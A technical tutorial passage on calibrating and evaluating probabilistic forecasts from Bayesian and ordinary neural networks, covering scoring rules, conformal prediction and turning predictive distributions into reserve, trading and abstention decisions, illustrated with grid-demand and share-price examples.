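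It is still unclear whether the pre-training collection contains anything like the series at hand. A Laplace approximation may not help, since the one Rosso and colleagues fitted to Phi-2 hardly responded to new data. The grid operator could instead run three or four foundation models from different developers and compare their forecasts. These models differ in training data as well as in random starts, so their disagreement should reflect more sources of uncertainty than an ordinary ensemble's, although models trained on much the same public data could still make the same errors.

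## Measuring and correcting calibration

The grid operator can judge any forecaster's error bars by comparing its past forecasts with the outcomes. There are several ways to summarise this comparison, and some fail to detect poor forecasts.

### Coverage and the probability integral transform

The coverage of a set of intervals is the share of outcomes that fall inside them:

coverage = (1/n) Σₜ 1{lₜ ≤ yₜ ≤ uₜ}

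Here lₜ and uₜ are the ends of the interval for day t, and 1{·} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Well-calibrated 90% intervals should have coverage close to 0.9, but chance alone moves the figure by about 3 percentage points over 100 independent days and 1.6 over a year. Coverage of 87% over 100 days is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The chance variation is larger if errors on neighbouring days are similar, as they usually are.

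Coverage also does not show which side the misses are on. If demand falls outside the 90% interval one day in ten, but always above it, coverage is exactly 90%, yet an operator who plans for the upper limit runs short twice as often as intended.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks calibration at every probability level at once. For each day, it is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred, z = F(y). On the ordinary day in the first example, the forecast was a rise of 2 gigawatts with a standard deviation of 2.16. If demand then rises by 5 gigawatts, z is 0.92. The z values of a calibrated forecaster spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them lie below 0.1 and half below 0.5. In a histogram of the z values, a U shape often means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle that they are too wide, and a slope that they are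 biased (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*).

To get a single number, one picks M probability levels αⱼ and averages the gaps:

calibration error = (1/M) Σⱼ |αⱼ − share of z values at or below αⱼ|

The previous section ranked foundation models by this pooled error. Sampling noise keeps it above zero even for perfect forecasts. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, allowed for this by simulating the error of a perfectly calibrated model. They trained networks with mixture heads on 57 datasets and found errors that were generally high but varied a lot. They count 11 of the 57 as significantly miscalibrated, although they also report p-values of zero for most of them, which would imply a larger number.

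### Expected calibration error

Forecasts of categories, such as whether demand will spike, need a different measure. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the category the model thinks most likely, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 60 forecasts have an average confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time, while another 40 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 65% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. It can also be zero for a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of spikes every day.

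The PIT has a similar weakness. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the outcome follows a standard normal distribution. Each day the forecaster draws an independent number from another standard normal and uses its absolute value as the width of a Cauchy distribution centred at zero, which has very heavy tails. The outcome divided by that width follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the PIT values are exactly uniform. The forecaster passes the test at every level, even though the widths are unrelated to the outcomes.

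Levi and colleagues therefore adapt ECE to regression. They order the days by predicted standard deviation, cut them into N bins, and compare the root of the mean predicted variance in each bin (RMV) with the root-mean-square error that actually occurred there (RMSE):

ENCE = (1/N) Σⱼ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ

If the model predicts a standard deviation of 2 for calm days and 4 for volatile ones, and the actual errors are 2.2 and 6, the score is the average of the relative gaps, 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.3. Random standard deviations would fail this test because errors would be equally large in every bin. A constant standard deviation of the right average size would score zero, so Levi and colleagues also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary.

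### Scores that cannot be gamed on average

A forecaster could reach 90% coverage by quoting an enormous interval on nine days out of ten and an interval of zero width on the tenth. Proper scoring rules remove the incentive to do this. A scoring rule S, written as a penalty, is proper if no forecast P has a lower expected penalty than Q when outcomes are drawn from the distribution Q. It is strictly proper if every forecast other than Q has a higher expected penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory.

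The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the outcome, so it is lower when the forecast gave the outcome a higher density. For a normal forecast it equals log σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ² + 0.92, which is the training loss of the Gaussian head plus a constant. An outcome five forecast standard deviations from the mean adds 12.5, so a single crisis day can determine which of two methods scores better. Gneiting and colleagues call this a lack of robustness, though a trader may think the crisis day should count heavily.

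The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution with a step at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The expression on the right is the energy score from the previous section, with X and X′ drawn from the forecast. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so training a quantile head on many levels comes close to minimising it. It has the same units as the outcome, here gigawatts, and reduces to the absolute error for a point forecast. It rewards probability placed near the outcome, not only exactly on it, and its penalty for a distant miss grows only in proportion to the distance.

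The two scores differ in which mistakes they penalise more. Suppose the operator's errors have a true standard deviation of 2.16 gigawatts, and three forecasters give distributions with the same centre but different standard deviations.

| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average NLL | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (half) | 59% | 3.00 | 1.32 |
| 2.16 (correct) | 90% | 2.19 | 1.22 |
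| 4.32 (double) | 99.9% | 2.51 | 1.42 |

The correct forecast scores best on both NLL and CRPS, but the overconfident forecaster scores worst on NLL and the cautious one scores worst on CRPS. Halving the forecast's width raises the CRPS by only 8%, even though the intervals then miss four times as often as they should. Serious overconfidence can therefore go unnoticed when a comparison reports only CRPS, so coverage is worth checking too. Whether either score tracks the cost of a bad reserve depends on the decision.

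For forecasts given as intervals instead of whole distributions, Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, and lower scores are better. An interval 7.1 gigawatts wide scores 7.1 if it contains the outcome and 27.1 if demand ends up 1 gigawatt above it. For yes-or-no events, the usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

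Meteorologists often report a skill score, the percentage improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With the Brier skill score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues state the aim of probabilistic forecasting as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". They illustrate it with 10,000 simulated days. Each day has its own level μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is μ plus standard normal noise. One can think of μ as everything that today's weather reveals about tomorrow. Four forecasters compete:

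- The ideal forecaster knows μ and quotes the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and quotes the long-run distribution, which has a variance of 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes the true distribution with a copy of it, shifted one unit up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised it, picks at random among three faulty forecasts, one too high, one too low and one too wide.

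| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

All four have PIT histograms that look flat, and they can be ranked by interval width and proper scores but not by coverage. The same difficulty arose with 5,136 real forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest. A naive method took the latest wind speed and added the 19 most recent errors, and its 90% intervals covered 89.2% of observations. The 90% intervals from a specialised method that switches between weather regimes covered 88.4%.

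Gneiting and colleagues also conjectured that the sharpest forecaster among the well calibrated ones is the ideal one. This fails if "well calibrated" means only a flat PIT histogram, and they construct a forecaster that passes that test with distributions narrower on average than the true ones. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) reports difficulty finding natural cases where the principle holds under that definition. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that a stricter condition, autocalibration, is enough for the principle to hold. A forecaster is autocalibrated if, across all the days when it issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Among such forecasters, the sharpest has the lowest expected score.

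### Good averages and bad months

Suppose a share price is calm on four days out of five, when its daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, and volatile on the fifth, when the standard deviation is 3%. A forecaster who quotes ±2.37% every day covers 90% of outcomes overall, but 98% on calm days and 57% on volatile days. Because volatile days come in clusters, a whole month can be volatile, and its 21 trading days would produce about nine misses instead of the expected two. To cover 90% of outcomes on both kinds of day, the intervals would need to be ±1.6% on calm days and ±4.9% on volatile days.

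ENCE does not detect this forecaster's fault because the predicted widths are all the same, so the bins mix calm and volatile days at random. Detecting it requires grouping the days by something other than predicted width, such as the size of recent moves, the season or the forecast temperature, and computing coverage for each group.

The groups must depend only on information available before the outcome. If the operator checks only the days when demand turned out to be exceptionally high, even an ideal forecaster will seem to have set its upper limits too low on most of them, because the days were selected by their outcomes. Small groups also make the coverage estimate noisy. With 40 heatwave days, its standard error is nearly 5 percentage points at 90% coverage, so a forecaster may get only a rough estimate for the days that matter most.

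### Rescaling the widths

*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) explains that Bayesian inference is automatically calibrated on average when parameters are drawn from the prior and the model then generates data from them. Calibration becomes a concern when the prior or the likelihood may be wrong, or when the computation is approximate. All three conditions apply to a neural network trained on electricity demand.

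The simplest correction is to multiply every predicted standard deviation σ by the same number. Suppose nominal 90% intervals, which are ±1.645σ for a normal distribution, cover only 82% of the held-out outcomes. A normal distribution has 82% of its probability within ±1.341 standard deviations, so if the errors are normal, the true standard deviation is 1.645/1.341 = 1.23 times σ. Multiplying by 1.23 widens the operator's interval on an ordinary day from ±3.6 to ±4.4 gigawatts.

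Levi and colleagues choose the factor s by minimising NLL on held-out data, which gives

s² = average of (y − μ)² / σ²

The two ways of finding s agree if the errors are normal, but the choice matters for share returns, which have heavier tails. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, normal intervals with the right variance cover 92% of outcomes at the 90% level but only 97.8% at the 99% level, so outcomes fall outside the 99% interval more than twice as often as they should. A single factor cannot correct both levels. It also leaves the ratio of interval widths between calm and volatile days unchanged, so it would not help the constant-width forecaster.

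### Isotonic recalibration

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) corrects every probability level separately. The method computes the z values on past data and uses isotonic regression to fit a function R, where R(p) is the share of z values at or below p. Isotonic regression assumes only that R never decreases. The corrected forecast is R(F(y)). If only 80 of 100 past outcomes fell below the model's 95% quantile, that quantile becomes the 80% quantile. The new 95% quantile is the model quantile that 95 of the 100 outcomes fell below, which might be its 99.5% quantile.

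They tested the correction on eight small datasets, measuring calibration by the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. For a network with Monte Carlo dropout, the average error fell from 0.125 to 0.030. A deep ensemble of five networks averaged 0.126 and a network with a learned dropout rate 0.146, but neither was corrected, so the comparison favours the corrected network. For Bayesian linear regression, the correction made calibration slightly worse on two of the eight datasets. On daily sales of a grocery item, a recurrent network's 90% intervals missed most of the outcomes before correction and contained about 90% of them afterwards.

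Kuleshov and colleagues fitted R on the same data that had trained the network and reported no significant overfitting. But networks often have much smaller errors on their training data than on new data, so fitting R on held-out days seems much safer. Levi and colleagues point out that an increasing function can always fit the z values perfectly, so the method will make any forecaster look calibrated, even one with random widths. In their tests on locating objects in images, the single factor s worked about as well as R.

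In a larger comparison, Dheur and Ben Taieb found that corrections fitted after training gave the best calibration, while adding a calibration penalty to the training loss gave a better balance between calibration and sharpness. They also proved that isotonic-style recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction, and they offer this as the reason it does so well.

### Split conformal prediction

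Conformal prediction sets interval widths from past errors, with a guarantee that holds however bad the model is. The common "split" version has four steps:

1. Train the forecaster on part of the data and hold back n days.
2. For each held-back day, compute a score for how badly the forecast missed, such as |y − μ|/σ.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
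4. For a new day, quote μ ± qσ.

With 99 held-back days, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new day is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With fewer than nine held-back days, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and only an infinitely wide interval has the 90% guarantee.

The choice of score determines how the interval's width varies. If the score is |y − μ|, the interval is equally wide every day, which is close to the baseline of putting last year's errors around each forecast. Dividing by σ makes the width follow the model's own uncertainty, which is where a Bayesian network might help. For a model that outputs quantiles, the score can be the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, counted as negative if it falls inside. The operator can also use signed errors,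 taking the 95th smallest of 99 values of (y − μ)/σ to set the reserve that demand exceeds one time in twenty.

The guarantee applies to average coverage across days, not to coverage during heatwaves. It also requires exchangeability, which means that any reordering of the days would have been equally probable. Time series violate this in at least two ways. Volatile days cluster, so a large error yesterday makes a large error today more likely. The process also changes, as when the arrival of heat pumps makes the new errors larger than all the old ones. In the share-price example, a fixed-width interval calibrated only on calm days would be ±1.645%, and it would cover 42% of outcomes on a volatile day.

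### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by adjusting the target as results come in. The forecaster wants a miss rate α, say 0.1, but builds today's interval with a working rate αₜ. After seeing the outcome, the forecaster updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Ten misses in a row would move the interval only from the 90% level to the 94.5% level. A larger γ reacts faster, but the width then fluctuates more on ordinary days.

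The method needs no exchangeability. After T days, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

whatever the outcomes were. The proof is short. The working rate cannot leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ, because below zero the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, and above one it is empty and cannot hit. Since the working rate is the running sum of the corrections, that sum must stay bounded too. With the settings above, the bound is 181/T. It takes 18,100 days, or about 72 years of trading, to fall to one percentage point. Practice is usually kinder than this worst case, but it is a promise about the very long run. It also says nothing about width, and a forecaster could meet it with the trick of nine enormous intervals and one empty one.

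Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share-price volatility, measured by squared daily returns. They fitted GARCH, the three-parameter formula of the previous section, to the latest 1,250 trading days and built 90% intervals from its relative errors over the same window. With a fixed α, coverage was far from 90% for long stretches, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it fell sharply during the 2008 crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed within the range that chance would produce. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, and report that the adaptive method did well on all 12. Each coverage figure is an average over 500 trading days, so the test does not show how the intervals performed in the worst weeks.

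This experiment used no neural network. GARCH with an adaptive conformal step takes seconds to fit, and it is the obvious baseline for a Bayesian volatility forecaster.

### Bayesian networks against corrected ordinary ones

The fairest test of a Bayesian network's calibration is to compare it with an ordinary network that has had one of these corrections. Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022) made this comparison in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, using 20 small public datasets of 194 to 35,000 rows and one simulated dataset. Every task was a yes-or-no classification, and every network had two hidden layers of four units. They trained the Bayesian version by variational inference, using a Gaussian that allows some correlation between weights. They corrected the ordinary version with a two-parameter logistic curve, a related curve based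 on the beta distribution, or isotonic regression.

Among five methods ranked by NLL, the Bayesian network had the best average rank, 2.10. The beta correction averaged 2.67, the uncorrected network 2.76, the logistic correction 3.19 and isotonic regression 4.29. The methods differed significantly overall, but only the difference between the Bayesian network and isotonic regression was clear. Borgohain and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks are competitive with corrected ones, if not better.

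Three of the Bayesian network's wins look suspicious. On these datasets the table gives:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Same, after each correction | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.012 |
| Landsat satellite | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.066 |
| Handwritten digits (shape features) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.0002 |

A forecaster who always quotes 10% for an event that happens one time in ten gets a score of 0.325, and the other two scores match the base rates of their datasets in the same way. The ordinary network had apparently learned nothing beyond these base rates, probably because training got stuck in such a small network. Correcting its forecasts afterwards could not add the missing information, but a second training run might have helped.

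Without those three and the simulated dataset, 17 datasets remain. The Bayesian network beat the uncorrected network on 12 of them and the beta-corrected network on nine, about as many as expected by chance. Correction sometimes raised the NLL. The beta correction tripled it on the vehicle dataset, from 0.108 to 0.332, and isotonic regression raised it from 0.58 to 1.78 on a breast-cancer dataset with 194 rows, where it had perhaps 30 rows to learn from. The study gives some support for Bayesian networks when data are too scarce to hold any back for correction, but little support otherwise.

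Newer results are less favourable to Bayesian deep networks. *Exact Stiefel Optimization for Probabilistic PLS* (2026) compared them with a linear probabilistic model on two datasets, one of breast tumours and one of blood cells. Before correction, the deep networks had average calibration errors of around 60–75%. Correction reduced these sharply, with conformal methods doing best, but it required an extra stage that uses up training data. The linear model's point predictions were not the most accurate, but it offered a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration without correction. Its developers had an interest in that result, but that would not easily explain such large errors in the deep networks.

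Gillis and Trappenberg rate the calibration of variational, sampled and dropout-based Bayesian networks as medium, below that of deep ensembles. They advise comparing methods with the same amount of computation, since much of the ensembles' advantage comes with several times the training. *CalArena* (2026) offers a sensible way to score calibration corrections. It tests dozens of them for classifiers on tabular and image data, using proper scores to measure how much calibration error each one removes and how much useful information it destroys.

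For regression, and for time series in particular, there still seems to be no clean comparison of a Bayesian network, an ensemble and a single network with a variance head after the same calibration correction. Such a comparison would measure their CRPS and their coverage in calm and volatile periods. Once all three are calibrated on average, the Bayesian network can only outperform the others by giving sharper forecasts or by widening its intervals on days when uncertainty is higher.

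### When the data shift

When conditions change, corrections learned on past data should be least reliable and weight uncertainty most useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an influential benchmark on this question in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers with seven methods, including dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten networks and temperature scaling, which corrects a classifier's probabilities with a single number. They then tested the classifiers on images altered by 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths.

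Every method became less accurate and less calibrated as the images were more heavily damaged. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on clean and slightly damaged images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose significantly with stronger damage. Dropout and ensembles were less affected, and ensembles did best overall. A single network of twice the width did no better than the original, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems. Networks with only a Bayesian last layer did worse on shifted images than ordinary networks.

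Ovadia and colleagues' test closest to forecasting used 37 million records of whether people clicked on an advertisement. They replaced a growing share of the categories in the inputs with random ones, to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. Ensembles had the best Brier score until more than 60% of the categories were random, when dropout overtook them. Temperature scaling scored worse than no correction.

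Later work has supported the main finding but complicated the rest. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe calibration on familiar data as a weak predictor of calibration under shift, and say that corrections fitted after training help only on familiar data. But HMC did poorly on damaged images, so the ensembles' success is not simple evidence for Bayesian averaging. In Daxberger and colleagues' tests, the last-layer Laplace approximation was no more than competitive with temperature scaling under realistic shifts. Dheur and Ben Taieb cite work from 2021 in which newer image classifiers were better calibrated than those of 2017, so networks may now need less correction.

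All the shifts in the 2019 benchmark altered the inputs, which can make the predictions of an ensemble's members diverge. The benchmark therefore does not cover a change like the arrival of heat pumps, which alters demand while the inputs still resemble the training data. An adaptive conformal interval would adjust after the first few misses, but the operator would still be short of reserve on those days.

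## From a predictive distribution to an action

An operator with well-calibrated forecasts still has to decide how much reserve to book. The forecast alone cannot settle that, because it contains nothing about the cost of an idle power station or a blackout. Decision theory puts those costs into a utility function u(a, y), a number for how good the result is when the decision-maker takes action a and the outcome is y. The Bayes act is the action with the highest expected utility under the predictive distribution:

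a* = argmaxₐ ∫ u(a, y) p(y | x, D) dy

*Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Roberts and Gal, 2018) gives a made-up diabetes example that assigns a loss to every wrong diagnosis. Suppose a network gives a patient a 50% chance of being healthy, 30% of having moderate diabetes and 20% of having severe diabetes. The table applies these losses to this patient.

| Diagnosis | Cost if healthy | Cost if moderate | Cost if severe | Expected cost |
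|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | £0 | £50 | £100 | £35.00 |
| Moderate | £40 | £0 | £35 | £27.00 |
| Severe | £45 | £30 | £0 | £31.50 |

"Healthy" is the most probable diagnosis and also the worst one to give. The Bayes act is to diagnose moderate diabetes.

### Protecting, reserving and abstaining

For many decisions the Bayes act reduces to a simple rule. Suppose the operator can cope with a rise of 6 gigawatts, and can pay a factory C in advance to shut down, which avoids a loss of L if demand rises further. Paying always costs C, and doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the larger rise, so the operator should pay when p is greater than C/L. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) writes the same threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

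Weight uncertainty changes the decision to pay the factory's fee only when it moves p across the threshold. In the example with three networks, averaging them gives a p of 3.2% on the ordinary day and 17.4% in the heatwave, while the middle network alone gives 2.3% on both days. If the fee is 5% of the loss, an operator who averages the networks pays only in the heatwave, and one who uses only the middle network never pays. If the fee is 1% of the loss, both pay on both days, and if it is 30%, neither pays on either day.

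Booking reserve is a choice of quantity. Suppose each idle gigawatt costs h and each missing gigawatt costs b, and the operator has booked enough for a rise of q. One more gigawatt would be idle with probability F(q) and needed with probability 1 − F(q). Adding reserve pays until hF(q) = b(1 − F(q)), so the best level satisfies

F(q) = b / (b + h)

This is the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing the demand. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives the rule for a shop that pays c for an item and loses p on each missed sale, where the right quantile is (p − c)/p. The operator's reserve, which falls short one time in twenty, is the right choice if a missing gigawatt costs 19 times as much as an idle one.

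With those costs, and if the averaged forecast is correct, the single network's reserve of 5.3 gigawatts costs less than 1% more than the best reserve on the ordinary day and 62% more than the best reserve in the heatwave.

The operator's total cost is (b + h) times the pinball loss at level b/(b + h), where b is the cost per unit of shortfall and h is the cost per unit of excess. If that level is 95%, a quantile head trained at 95% is therefore trained to minimize the operator's own costs, without a posterior over the weights.

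More generally, one can score a forecast by the cost of the action it leads to. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, point out that such a score is proper, so the true distribution always ranks first, but that the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can change from one score to another. The table illustrates this with the three forecasters in the CRPS comparison, whose errors have a true standard deviation of 2.16 gigawatts. It gives their expected costs as multiples of the cost of one idle gigawatt.

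| Stated standard deviation | Cost if a missing gigawatt costs 19 | Cost if a missing gigawatt costs 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (half) | 6.8 | 15.6 |
| 2.16 (correct) | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 4.32 (double) | 7.1 | 10.1 |

Using the overconfident forecaster costs slightly less than using the cautious one at the lower shortage cost, but far more at the higher one.

Under squared error, a forecaster needs only the predictive variance to decide whether to abstain. Suppose the loss is (y − a)² for a forecast a, or a fixed c for passing the day to a human expert. The expected squared error is the predictive variance plus the squared distance between a and the predictive mean. The best forecast is therefore the mean, and its expected loss is the variance, so the forecaster should abstain when the variance exceeds c. With c = 9, a forecaster using the averaged networks abstains in the heatwave, when the variance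 is 14.67, but not on the ordinary day, when it is 4.67. With the single network, the forecaster never abstains, because the variance is always 4.

A fixed c is a simplification, because the expert cannot predict the noise either. If the expert's average squared error is the noise variance plus 3, the noise variance cancels when the two expected errors are compared, and the forecaster should abstain when the epistemic variance alone exceeds 3.

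### How much to bet

Traders choose a position, which is the amount to invest, and often judge the results by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Spears, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Investment sizing with deep learning prediction uncertainties for high-frequency Eurodollar futures trading*, sketch the best positions in an appendix to their experiment with interest-rate futures. Take N trades with uncorrelated returns, where trade i has mean return μᵢ (above the risk-free rate) and variance σᵢ². With positions αᵢ, the Sharpe ratio is

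S = Σ αⱼμⱼ / √(Σ αⱼ²σⱼ²)

Setting its derivative with respect to αᵢ to zero gives

αᵢ = (μᵢ / σᵢ²) × (Σ αⱼ²σⱼ² / Σ αⱼμⱼ)

The factor in the second bracket is the same for every trade, so each position should be proportional to the trade's mean divided by its variance. Doubling every position leaves the Sharpe ratio S unchanged, so S determines only the relative sizes. The overall scale depends on the investor's appetite for risk. For example, if the return r is normally distributed, the Bayes act for an investor with utility −exp(−λαr) is α = μ/(λσ²), where a larger λ means more caution.

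For the trader with a predicted return of 0.5%, the rule makes the bet 278 times as large when the typical error is 0.3% as when it is 5%. Taking one trade of each kind in equal amounts gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.20, and sizing the two trades by the rule raises it to 1.67.

The formula treats the estimated means and variances as exact, so the gain is real only if they are right. A variance estimate that is half the true value makes the bet twice as large as it should be. The derivation also assumes that returns are uncorrelated, which is doubtful for neighbouring futures contracts. With correlated returns, the best positions are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix and μ is now the vector of mean returns. Spears and colleagues' networks forecast a covariance matrix, but their sizing rule uses only the variances on its diagonal.

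### What doubt about the mean does to the bet

Epistemic uncertainty can shrink a trader's position by increasing the predictive variance or by pulling the predictive mean towards the prior. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose a trader expects a share to gain 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 1% for daily noise and 0.1% for uncertainty about the mean. In squared percentage points, the variance of tomorrow's return is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. If the trader sizes the position in proportion to expected return divided by variance, including uncertainty about the mean makes the position about 1% smaller, which is hardly enough to justify using a Bayesian network.

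This uncertainty matters much more over a longer holding period because the variance it adds grows with the square of the number of days, as in the two-year demand forecast.

| Days held | Variance from noise | Variance from doubt about the mean | Position, relative to ignoring the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 250 | 250 | 625 | 29% |

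After 100 days the two variances are equal, and a trader who keeps a fixed position should hold half as much. A trader who re-estimated the mean as returns came in would adjust the position along the way, since 100 more observations would halve the mean's posterior variance.

Shrinkage affects even a one-day bet. Let the prior for the daily mean be a normal distribution around zero with variance v, because most trading ideas earn nothing, and let the data give an estimate m with variance s². The posterior mean is then

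m × v / (v + s²)

An estimate of 0.05% from 100 days of data has a variance of 1/100, or 0.01. If the prior variance is also 0.01, the posterior mean is 0.025%, and the position halves. A more sceptical trader, whose prior standard deviation is 0.05% instead of 0.1%, would cut the position to a fifth. The answer depends heavily on the prior, which ought to come from something like the record of past trading ideas. (Investors who plan for the worst plausible mean cut their positions by a different rule.)

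For a trader who bets daily, shrinkage is by far the larger effect in this example, but it does not require a Bayesian neural network. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and in a linear model with Gaussian noise the peak of the posterior is also its mean, so ordinary training with the right amount of weight decay gives exactly the shrunken forecast. The match is only rough for deep networks because they are not linear, but an ordinary network with well-tuned weight decay may already provide much of the benefit. A fair test of whether Bayesian averaging improves trading would compare it with such a network.

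### Single and repeated decisions

If the costs are known, a one-off decision needs only the total predictive distribution. Substituting the posterior predictive integral into the expected utility gives

∫ [ ∫ u(a, y) p(y | x, w) dy ] p(w | D) dw

which is the same number whether one averages the forecasts first and then the utilities, or the other way round. Two forecasters with the same total distribution should take the same action, even if one attributes all the doubt to noise and the other attributes it all to the weights.

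This changes when one unknown affects several outcomes. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. The first is that each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of heads. The second is that the coin always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance that this is heads. Both give the same probability of heads on the next toss, but the probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first belief and 1 in 3 under the second.

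Suppose one person knows that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. Another knows that a coin always lands on the same side, with a two-thirds chance that the side is heads. Each can bet £1 at even odds on each of ten tosses. If they must bet on heads every time, both expect to win £3.33, with a standard deviation of £3.0 for the first person and £9.4 for the second. If they can change sides, the second person should bet on heads once and then on whichever side came up, for an expected win of £9.33. The first person learns nothing about the coin from the first toss. Epistemic uncertainty therefore makes a fixed series of bets riskier and a small trial bet valuable.

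Choosing a combination raises the same issue, even when no learning is involved. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films out of four to a viewer of one of two types. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance of pleasing an unknown viewer, while films 1 and 2 each have 50%. But films 1 and 2 appeal to opposite types, so recommending both almost guarantees one success, whereas recommending films 3 and 4 fails more than 10% of the time. Similarly, an investor who buys the ten shares with the highest forecasts risks having them all disappoint together if the forecasts depend on the same uncertain network weight.

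Decisions in these cases depend on the joint predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities of several outcomes together. *From Predictions to Decisions* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, acting on an approximate joint distribution instead of the exact one lowers the average reward by at most √(2d), where d is the approximation's expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact distribution. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses joint forecasts for two copies of the same image to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If learning the first label changes the forecast for the second, more data can reduce the uncertainty.

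Most calibration tests score one outcome at a time, so they cannot detect errors in the joint distribution. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found clear differences between methods on simulated problems once it scored ten outcomes jointly. Using the same draw of the weights for a whole path, as in the two-year demand forecast, preserves the dependence between outcomes.

### Fitting inference to the loss

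With an exact posterior, one can compute the distribution first and consider losses afterwards. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues showed that this separation can fail when the posterior is approximate. In their example, an operator must decide whether to shut down a nuclear plant whose temperature is uncertain. The posterior has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical point. A Gaussian fitted by the usual variational method covers only the large hump. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the posterior does better, but still gives too little probability to overheating. A third Gaussian fits the posterior badly overall but leads to the right decision.

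Their remedy, loss-calibrated inference, puts the utility into the approximation. It alternates between two steps:

1. Fit q to the posterior multiplied by the utility of the current action, so that q is most accurate where the utility is high.
2. Choose the best action under the new q.

Adding a large constant to every utility makes the multiplication have almost no effect, and the method reduces to ordinary variational inference. The procedure might settle on a poor initial action, because its first step favours weights under which the current action looks good.

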